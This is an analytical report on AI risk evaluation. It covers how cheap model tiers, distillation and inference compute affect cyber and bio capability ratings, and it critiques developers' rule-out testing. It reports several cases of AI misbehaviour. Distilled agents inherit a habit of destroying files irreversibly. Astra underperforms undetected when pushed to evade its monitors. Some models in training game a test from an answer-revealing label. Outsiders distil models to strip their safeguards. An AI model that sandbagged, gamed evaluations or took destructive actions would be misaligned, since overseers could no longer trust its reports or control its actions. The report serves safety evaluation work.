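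An attacker who rents a model cares about its price. Raschka loosely maps the GPT-5.6 tiers onto different training budgets, and this example assumes, as a guess, that Luna's was a tenth of Sol's. At launch, Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much as Sol's, so using 25 times as many tokens with Luna would have cost five times as much as using Sol.

The effort setting alone may not add that much compute. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* estimated that Sol cost $0.18 per task at low effort and $0.95 at max on a general index of AI ability. At the 1.4 rate, that 5.3-fold increase makes up for a training gap of about 3.3 times. A cheap tier that is further behind would need repeated attempts or a much longer run to catch up, so an evaluator who only turns its effort up to max has not tested everything a patient user could get from it.

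### Hard and long tasks

A single exchange rate also hides how much depends on the difficulty of the task. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed this early on, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They gave a small model extra compute on mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. Both sides had the same total compute, including training. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens a model generates in use divided by the number it trained on, the small model can spend

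M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

times its usual inference compute. (The 3 is the ratio of 6N to 2N.) With M = 14, this comes to about 258 times for R = 0.16, 63 times for R = 0.79 and 16 times for R = 22.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when R was low and its compute budget was large, while the larger model tended to do better on the hardest problems and when R was high. Someone who rents a finished model pays nothing extra for its training, so misuse is closest to the high-R case, which was less favourable to the small model.

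In a later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters and extra inference compute beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best way to use the extra compute depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and a second model that scored the reasoning.

The two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison than the mixed curves behind the exchange rate, because OpenAI released them on the same day. For the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools while talking to a customer. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, though each gain is measured between only two settings, low and high effort. *From Approximation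 to Emergence* (2026) offers a plausible reason why size and thinking can reinforce each other. A larger model may generate better and more varied candidate solutions, and judge them more accurately.

Small models fall furthest behind on long problems. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It varied the models' size but not their reasoning effort. The tasks were simple and adjustable in length, such as adding a list of numbers or checking that brackets match, with 100 problems at each length.

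The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the problem. Ignoring the small corrections in the fitted formula, it is

p(n) ≈ e^(−n/ν),

where n is the length and ν, the decay scale, is the length at which success has dropped to about 37%. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size raised it by a factor of about 1.6. Larger models did not reach their correct answers in fewer tokens.

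These figures give a rough idea of how much compute repeated attempts would take, assuming that someone can recognise the right sum, that attempts are independent and that all are about equally long. A success takes 1/p(n) attempts on average.

| Numbers to add | Attempts, 1.5 billion parameters | Attempts, 70 billion parameters | Operations used by the small model, relative to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
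| 100 | 44 | 1.3 | 0.7 times |
| 200 | 1,950 | 1.7 | 24 times |
| 300 | 86,000 | 2.3 | 810 times |

The small model takes less compute to add 100 numbers but is impractical for 300. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that training compute and inference compute can be traded off only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. A user could avoid most of the difficulty by splitting the list into batches of ten, and a good agent might do this unprompted. So the table applies best to tasks that neither the model nor its user can break into parts and check along the way.

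Some long tasks are hard to split because the model has to keep track of a lot of information at once. In LayerLens' *GPT-5.6 Benchmark Review*, Sol scored 91.5% on a test of recall from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and Luna scored 41.3%. This is only one benchmark from a vendor's review, but if the result holds up, extra reasoning could hurt Luna on such tasks, since every step adds to what it has to remember.

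### Missing knowledge and missing reasoning

More thinking can help a model combine facts it already has, but usually can't make up for a fact it lacks. Repeated attempts don't help much with a missing fact either, because a model with a close to zero chance of producing it on one attempt still has only a small chance over a hundred.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked each of nine models to estimate 400 population statistics at low, medium and high reasoning effort. One statistic was the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models had no web access and had probably never seen most of the exact figures, so they had to estimate from related knowledge. At every effort level, the median error was about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study. When results were pooled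 across models, effort had no significant effect on accuracy.

OpenAI's models were an exception. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 77% to 64%, so GPT-5-mini at high effort beat GPT-5.2 at low effort. The comparison is a little unfair because the models declined to answer different shares of the questions, and the ones they answered may have been easier. Still, Hobor and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge fits the Claude results better than the OpenAI ones, since GPT-5.2 evidently had knowledge it didn't use at low effort.

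The Meta results show the same pattern, but less strongly. Going from low to high effort added an average of 0.34 on problems labelled biology and 0.35 on chemistry, about half as much as the 0.69 on planning and 0.81 on reasoning about time. *GIM* avoids specialist knowledge by design, so its biology problems probably understate how much a lack of obscure knowledge would lower a model's score.

### Which dangerous tasks favour which route

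A cheap tier with a large inference budget is most dangerous on tasks where success is easy to recognise and failure has few consequences. Finding a known type of flaw in software that the attacker can run on their own machine is a good example. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that easy, reliable checks could allow a much larger trade than their general rule, with a million times the inference compute replacing a thousand times the training compute, and they mentioned hacking as a possible case. An evaluator who wants to know whether Luna reaches a cyber threshold should therefore give it far more tokens than Sol would need.

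A larger model is better suited to a long intrusion into a defended network, because retries are risky and a model that makes a small mistake every ten steps will rarely get through a hundred. A larger model is probably also better suited to developing a wholly new kind of exploit, because the attacker can check the finished exploit but gets little feedback on the ideas that lead to it.

Advice on biological weapons depends more on knowledge. World-Class Bio, a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If a smaller tier never learned such specialist details, max effort is unlikely to produce them. A smaller tier has more to gain from a long run on another SecureBio test, in which an agent tries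 to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it, because the agent can run its code and correct it.

A user can also sometimes supply the knowledge a model lacks. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search made estimates worse overall. Only the weakest model tested, GPT-5.2 at low effort, seemed to benefit, and that could have been chance. A more informative experiment for a rating would give a cheap tier the relevant papers and repeat the questions it failed. If it then succeeds, the missing knowledge offers little protection against a user who can find those papers. If it still fails, the evaluator can raise the token budget to see whether the problem was reasoning.

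## What distillation passes from a large model to a small one

Whether a cheap tier contains dangerous knowledge depends partly on how its developer made it. One common method is *distillation*, in which a large model (the teacher) helps train a smaller one (the student). The student learns from the teacher's outputs rather than its weights, so it can pick up some of the teacher's abilities and habits without others.

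### How distillation works

The developer collects prompts, runs the teacher on them, and records either its finished answers or its probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text. After discarding any poor answers, the developer trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.

At each position, training tries to reduce

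loss = −Σ q(a) × ln p(a),

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token, and p(a) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is 0.986. It reaches its minimum of 0.802 when the student matches the teacher exactly. The difference, 0.184, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

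If the teacher supplies only written answers, the student is trained to treat each token in them as the single right choice, and it doesn't learn which other tokens the teacher gave nearly as much probability. But anyone who can read the teacher's answers can use this method, including people outside the company.

A student trained on fixed answers may also never have seen how to recover from a mistake it makes halfway through a proof, because the teacher's own proof did not contain that mistake. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at each step. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the method's growing use, sometimes together with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

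A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Song and Zheng cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which stronger teachers improved a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made it worse. A big improvement in a flagship model may therefore carry over only partly to the smaller models distilled from it.

Developers have other ways to make a cheap model. *Pruning* removes weights or whole layers from a trained model, and *quantization* stores the weights with less precision. A developer can also train a small model from scratch on ordinary text, or combine several of these methods. Developers often do not say which methods they used for a given tier, although knowing would help a rater. A quantized flagship is the same model with rounded weights, so it probably keeps most of the original's dangerous abilities. A small model trained from scratch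 on the flagship's data may have learned from the same hazardous papers, even without distillation.

### What the student gains

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the best-known case in January 2025. It trained six existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on these six models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives their scores on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for high-school students), the GPQA Diamond science questions and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

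| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
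| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's mathematics score with a twentieth as many parameters. The reduction in computation is much smaller than the reduction in size, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token.

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not reason before answering. But on the science questions, it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o and only 9 points above random guessing. It started as a specialist mathematics model, so not all of its skill came from R1. Still, the pattern suggests that a small student learns a way of reasoning more easily than it stores facts. If so, a distilled tier will probably come closer to its teacher in hacking than in biology, where obscure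 knowledge matters more.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the distilled model's 72.6%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for smaller models. Seven of its eight base models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, improved more with reinforcement learning than with distillation on the same mathematics questions. The distillation runs went through the data only once, which may have limited their gains.

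A developer can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek expected could substantially improve its distilled models. A cheap tier that gets extra reinforcement learning in one domain, such as hacking, could become better at it than its teacher. The teacher's ability is therefore not necessarily an upper limit for a distilled tier.

### Dangerous knowledge

A student model can pick up dangerous information from its teacher, but it may already have it from earlier training. R1's students were already trained Qwen and Llama models, so they could contain information about dangerous viruses even if none of the 800,000 distillation samples mentioned one. A developer that wants to keep such information out has to address both the distillation samples and the student's earlier training.

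Filtering the original training text works fairly well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons. The resulting models did badly on tests related to biological threats but kept their general ability. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

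Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering a subject out of the training data lowers performance on that subject more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for a flagship model. They also found that filtering is less effective when it starts later in training, as *DETER* (2026) notes. A developer who starts from an unfiltered model therefore probably can't make up for the lack of earlier filtering by filtering only the distillation data.

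Filtering the distillation data can greatly reduce how much a student memorises. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), removing the examples that a student had memorised and repeating the distillation cut the number of memorised examples from 706 to four. But students can also learn about subjects missing from their own training data, as *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) describes, though they easily forgot this knowledge when they switched teachers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that even harmless-looking answers from a stronger model can make a weaker model more capable at hazardous tasks. A developer therefore can't justify a low rating just by showing that the distillation data contained nothing dangerous.

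Another approach is *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to stop showing an unwanted ability. It usually hides the ability without removing it, and a little more training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation could make the removal last. They trained models with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for dangerous knowledge. In a second set of experiments, the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

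Lee and colleagues first trained a clean model that had never seen the unwanted material, then had two students copy its outputs. One student started from weights that already contained the unwanted ability, and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the clean model almost perfectly. The researchers then trained each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps. The first student relearned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the clean model. Two students can therefore look equally safe on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though someone with access to the weights could restore that knowledge much more easily in one than in the other.

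Developers usually have no clean model to copy, so the next experiment used an unlearned model as the teacher. Students with random starting weights still relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the teacher's unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, one technique left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best technique, and that teacher's student was less resistant to relearning. In *DUET* (2026), a teacher damaged by aggressive unlearning similarly passed the damage on to its student, which still did not unlearn well.

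Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by starting from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. A developer who plans to distil a cheap tier anyway will already use most of this compute, so unlearning first would add relatively little. The main experiments used tiny models and students of the same size as their teachers, though the method also helped on a more realistic test of weapons-related knowledge.

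A developer can also confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and remove those weights later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that this produces two models from one training run, and that the developer could restrict the one with the dangerous knowledge to trusted users.

### Safety training

Distillation passes on a large model's tendency to refuse harmful requests less reliably than its abilities. A developer who distils skill in mathematics or programming may include few examples of refusal in the training data, and the training can make the small model less likely to refuse than it was before.

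*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six R1 students with the models they started from. The table shows how often each model recognised risky content in Chinese multiple-choice questions.

| Starting model | Before distillation (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5 | 54.4 |
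| Qwen Math, 7 billion | 70.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 | 82.6 |

The three safest models all got worse, while two of the three weakest improved. Recognising risky content depends partly on ability, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model may have improved because the R1 samples taught it more Chinese. When responding to risky questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for its starting model.

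The same student did worse in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often models responded safely to unsafe requests. On a broad test based on company policies and government regulations, distillation cut its rate of safe responses from 52.9% to 46.0%. On requests to misuse a tool for running code, the rate fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. R1 scored 51.6% and 49.6% on the two tests, so the student was less safe than both its starting model and its teacher. Copying R1's behavior therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the training probably damaged safeguards that Llama already had.

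The student's greater ability also made its unsafe answers more harmful. Zhou and colleagues found that, on questions both models answered unsafely, the student gave more useful help than the original Llama. A rater who counts only refusals would miss this difference.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the basic finding. Distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests. All the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

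Developers can repair much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues trained R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with samples of reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. Developers can also make safety a goal of the distillation itself. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the student learned safety from a teacher that refused almost everything, including harmless requests, without picking up the teacher's habit of refusing those.

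Distillation is meant to pass the teacher's ability to the student and tends to do so, but safety needs separate work. Yet *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) observes that evaluations of students usually check whether they kept the teacher's ability, but not its safety. A developer should test a cheap tier's refusals after its final round of training, even if the flagship has passed the same tests.

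### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the training.

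Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA.

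Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not essential. But their main model had only 160 million parameters, against 7 billion for the Qwen model. When the student was a copy of the teacher, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase in probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student were different sizes, only 18% of students did so, which is still more than chance would explain, and the median increase was 1.9 points.

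*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through number lists between two 7-billion-parameter models from different developers. Models in a commercial family may share data and training methods but usually differ in size, so strong transfer through unrelated data seems unlikely unless the developer made one model by further training a copy of another. On-policy distillation deserves more caution, because Tang and colleagues found it passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than number lists did.

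The most worrying results concern agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They removed every record of these tasks that mentioned deletion and trained student models on the rest. When given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

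Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Part of the increase came from the distillation format, since students of a teacher trained to take reversible actions also became more destructive. The format's effect disappeared once the agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the teacher that favored deletion remained. In this more realistic test, that teacher's students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

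The habit also passed in both directions between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, raising the destructive rate by 13 to 15 points. Neither keyword filtering nor a second model that checked the records prevented the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method that detects and blocks hidden traits not identified in advance, but tested it on only one 7-billion-parameter model.

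Most of these experiments use small open models, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models to future work. The traits are also propensities, so a capability test could miss them. If testers find an unwanted behavior in a flagship, such as Sol's attacks on decoy systems, they should check for it in the distilled tiers too, even if the training data look clean.

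### Distillation by outsiders

People outside the company that developed a model can also distil it, using only its answers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) points out that LoRA has made this cheap. The outsider's student has none of the developer's safeguards. Filters on dangerous answers, account monitoring and bans on abusive users are part of the developer's service, and the outsider decides whether the student learns to refuse anything.

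If a developer judges a flagship safe to release because of its safeguards, that judgement does not cover a student model that an outsider distils from it. The student will often be less capable than the flagship, but the developer has not tested it and can't withdraw it. Anyone rating the student has to treat it as a new model with its own capabilities and safeguards.

### How long a low rating lasts

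A low risk rating for one small model is weak evidence that the next will also be low-risk, because small models soon match old flagships. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. The table pairs cheaper tiers with earlier flagships from the same developer that scored similarly on the index.

| Cheaper tier | Score | Earlier flagship | Score | Months between releases |
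|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 156.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 143.1 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | 148.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, March 2026 | 146.2 | o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | 11 |

The scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, so the gaps in months are rough. Distillation may explain only part of how small models catch up, since better data and training methods also help.

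Open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best of them have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the practical lag may be closer to eight months than four.

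In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 lag frontier models by 6 to 12 months. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Small open models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so their real lag may be somewhat longer.

These lags suggest roughly when to check again. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If general ability were a good guide to hacking ability, the best open-weight models would reach the same level between January and May 2027, and models that can run on a gaming graphics card would reach it between March and September 2027. The dates could be later, because small models struggle with long tasks, or earlier, if attackers give them very large token budgets.

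A model's risk can rise above its rating even if its weights never change, as attackers find better tools for it and token prices fall. If the weights are public, attackers can also train it further. A low rating should include its date and the token budget and tools used in the test. The developer should repeat the test for every new version of a tier. A tier that stays on sale should also be retested more than once a year, since all four cheaper tiers in the table caught up with a former flagship within a year.

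## When a test of the top configuration can clear the rest

A developer that has to keep retesting every tier will want to do the most expensive tests only once. The rule-out argument lets it test the top configuration and apply the result to the others:

1. The top configuration is below the threshold.
2. No other configuration is more capable than the top one in that domain.
3. So every configuration is below the threshold.

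The conclusion follows from the premises, so the hard part is showing that both are true. To rule out Critical cyber capability for GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied on long tests of Sol for the first premise and mainly on cheaper proxy tests of all three tiers for the second.

### How OpenAI tested Sol

The main test was VulnLMP, an internal evaluation of whether a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into attacks. The model gets the program's source code and a research harness, software that can keep many lines of investigation going for days. The targets included the browsers Chromium and Firefox.

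The model first chooses a part of the program to attack, builds tools for that target and looks for inputs that crash it. Most crashes are of little use to an attacker, so the model has to reproduce each one, find its cause and work out whether the flaw offers any control over the program. A capability of this kind, such as being able to read or change the program's memory, is called an *exploitation primitive*. A full attack on a browser usually chains several together. A separate verifier judged whether the model had succeeded, and it required reproducible proof of a security impact rather than just a crash.

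Sol found credible memory flaws in hardened programs and turned some of them into primitives, including one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI blamed poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to develop them, rather than too narrow a search. If that is right, adding more agents would probably not have changed the result, since extra agents mostly widen the search.

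VulnLMP covers only one of the two routes to Critical. OpenAI had results from outside testers for the other, a novel end-to-end attack. AISI found that Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On Doing Life, a simulated network with somewhat better security, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them, which is well short of Critical.

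Irregular tested Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges based on real software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197, and none of the nine in the hardest group, called Elite. The Elite result can't show that Sol is below Critical, because a model that has reached Critical can fail those challenges too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that Astra, which did reach Critical, solved none of its seven Elite challenges.

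Later comparisons with Astra support the rule-out better. On Sandbox Bench, whose 22 challenges mostly involve previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser, with up to 64 subagents and no hints. It produced a working exploit in 29 hours, though against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Sol's campaigns had lasted several days, with some redirection, so lack of time probably doesn't explain its failure. OpenAI has since replaced VulnLMP with automated benchmarks and expert-led tests like the browser test.

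### Pro and ultra modes

Ruling out a risk requires testing the strongest configuration a user could put together. Parallel modes make a risk harder to rule out, because developers sell them as better than the ordinary model but often publish no separate safety results for them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, a mode that runs gpt-5-thinking with parallel compute. OpenAI did not repeat its general safety tests on this mode because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". But it tested the mode on biology, because parallel compute can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold. This policy is sensible, since a small gain matters most when a model is near a threshold. OpenAI also ran its dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity than developers could select, so the top configuration in a test can be one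 that isn't available to customers.

Other Pro modes got less attention. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 system card, saying that both used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the point of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro included in the published charts.

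In March 2026, Mahajan and a co-author made a similar complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro and the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.4 release covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and the co-author had noticed the problem by accident, after they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking model they meant to test. The Pro results were considerably better.

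One commenter replied that a Pro model is probably the ordinary model plus software that collects several attempts and picks the best. If OpenAI has shown that the ordinary model is safe even when an attacker adds such software, Pro should be safe too. Outsiders can also roughly imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times. Mahajan and the co-author then corrected their post, accepting that Pro was probably built this way and that others had raised the issue before them. They still wanted tests of the whole system, though they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards.

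The reply is right in principle, but whether it holds here depends on how OpenAI tested the ordinary model. A test that allows one attempt per question reveals little about a product that makes ten attempts and selects well among them. A developer that doesn't want to test each Pro mode separately could instead publish how many attempts it gave the ordinary model and how it selected the best one.

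The text of the GPT-5.6 card never mentions ultra mode. This probably doesn't matter for ruling out the Critical level in cyber, because VulnLMP ran many investigations in parallel for days, which likely took more compute than ultra's default four agents would use. The omission is more serious for biology, because OpenAI describes no comparable parallel search in its Critical tests there.

Other faults in a test can hide more capability than leaving out a mode does. Ultra mode added only about 3 points to Sol's launch score on SEC-Bench Pro, bringing it to 74.3%. OpenAI later found that the benchmark's public grader capped scores. With an improved grader, Sol reached 79.1% without ultra, although the later runs may also have used more tokens.

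Refusals can also make a capable model look weak. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, but 90.0% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. To avoid this problem, OpenAI also runs its Critical biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for. When the evaluator Apollo Research gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, Sol's accuracy did not drop. But Astra could underperform without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't affect the rule-out for GPT-5.6 much, but it will make future rule-outs less certain if top models get better at hiding what they can do.

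### Exceptions that may be noise

The GPT-5.6 tiers rank in the expected order on hacking tests. On the 63 puzzles OpenAI used as a proxy test, Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. On ExploitGym, Terra scored close to GPT-5.5 and Luna close to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had already rated both older models below Critical, which is a second reason to clear Luna and, to a lesser extent, Terra.

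The order is less reliable in biology. Terra scored highest of the three tiers on the laboratory-knowledge test, at 84.1%, above the 80% indicative threshold. But this score counts refusals as correct, so a more cautious model can score higher without knowing more. The test also has only 60 questions, so a score of 84% has a standard error of about 5 points, and OpenAI thought the test had become too easy. Terra's lead is therefore weak evidence that it knows more biology than Sol.

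A protein-binding test produced an even less meaningful reversal. The model must identify which of five candidate proteins will bind to a target. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.0%, a difference of about two successes across the dataset's 492 binding sites.

The scores are also suspiciously low. Only one candidate in each set was correct, so naming one at random would be right 20% of the time on a single attempt. No model came close to that, even with four attempts. OpenAI had not told the models how many candidates were correct, so they probably named too many or none, and the test may have measured that tendency more than knowledge of proteins. OpenAI retired the test after some versions of a model in training inferred the number from a label containing "single_true".

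GPT-5.5 Pro's designs for DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, in 16.5% of tasks, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.5 and 13.7% for Sol. If each model tried each of the 550 tasks once, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.2 points, so chance could explain the gap. Pro mode's parallel compute may also have helped. If it did, an older model in Pro mode was stronger than the new flagship without it, and OpenAI should have tested Sol in Pro mode too.

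OpenAI introduced three Critical biology tests with Astra and kept one older test. The table shows the best result it reported for each model.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble well | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.40 |
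| Predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.463 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.9 | 12.58 |

Astra is far ahead of the other two in hacking but led on only one of these four tests. Some of the gaps are tiny and may be noise. Even so, an evaluator can't assume the top configuration in one domain is also the top in another.

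OpenAI did not run these tests on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High threshold. This is the same rule-out argument, with an earlier family's flagship as the top configuration. Its weakness is that the High tests cover laboratory troubleshooting while the Critical tests cover biological design, and a model can be worse than another at the first but better at the second. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on TroubleshootingBench (45.3% against 48.0%) but slightly above it on the virus-shell and cell-entry tests. Luna is probably still below Critical, but the better reason to think so is that much stronger general models are also well short of the thresholds.

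### Exceptions that look real

A smaller model outperformed a larger one in a 2025 hacking test. OpenAI gave each GPT-5 model 30 attempts at each of five simulated network attacks. Without help, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one scenario twice, while the larger gpt-5-thinking solved none. That alone could be luck, since two successes placed at random among the 60 attempts at that scenario would both go to the smaller model about a quarter of the time.

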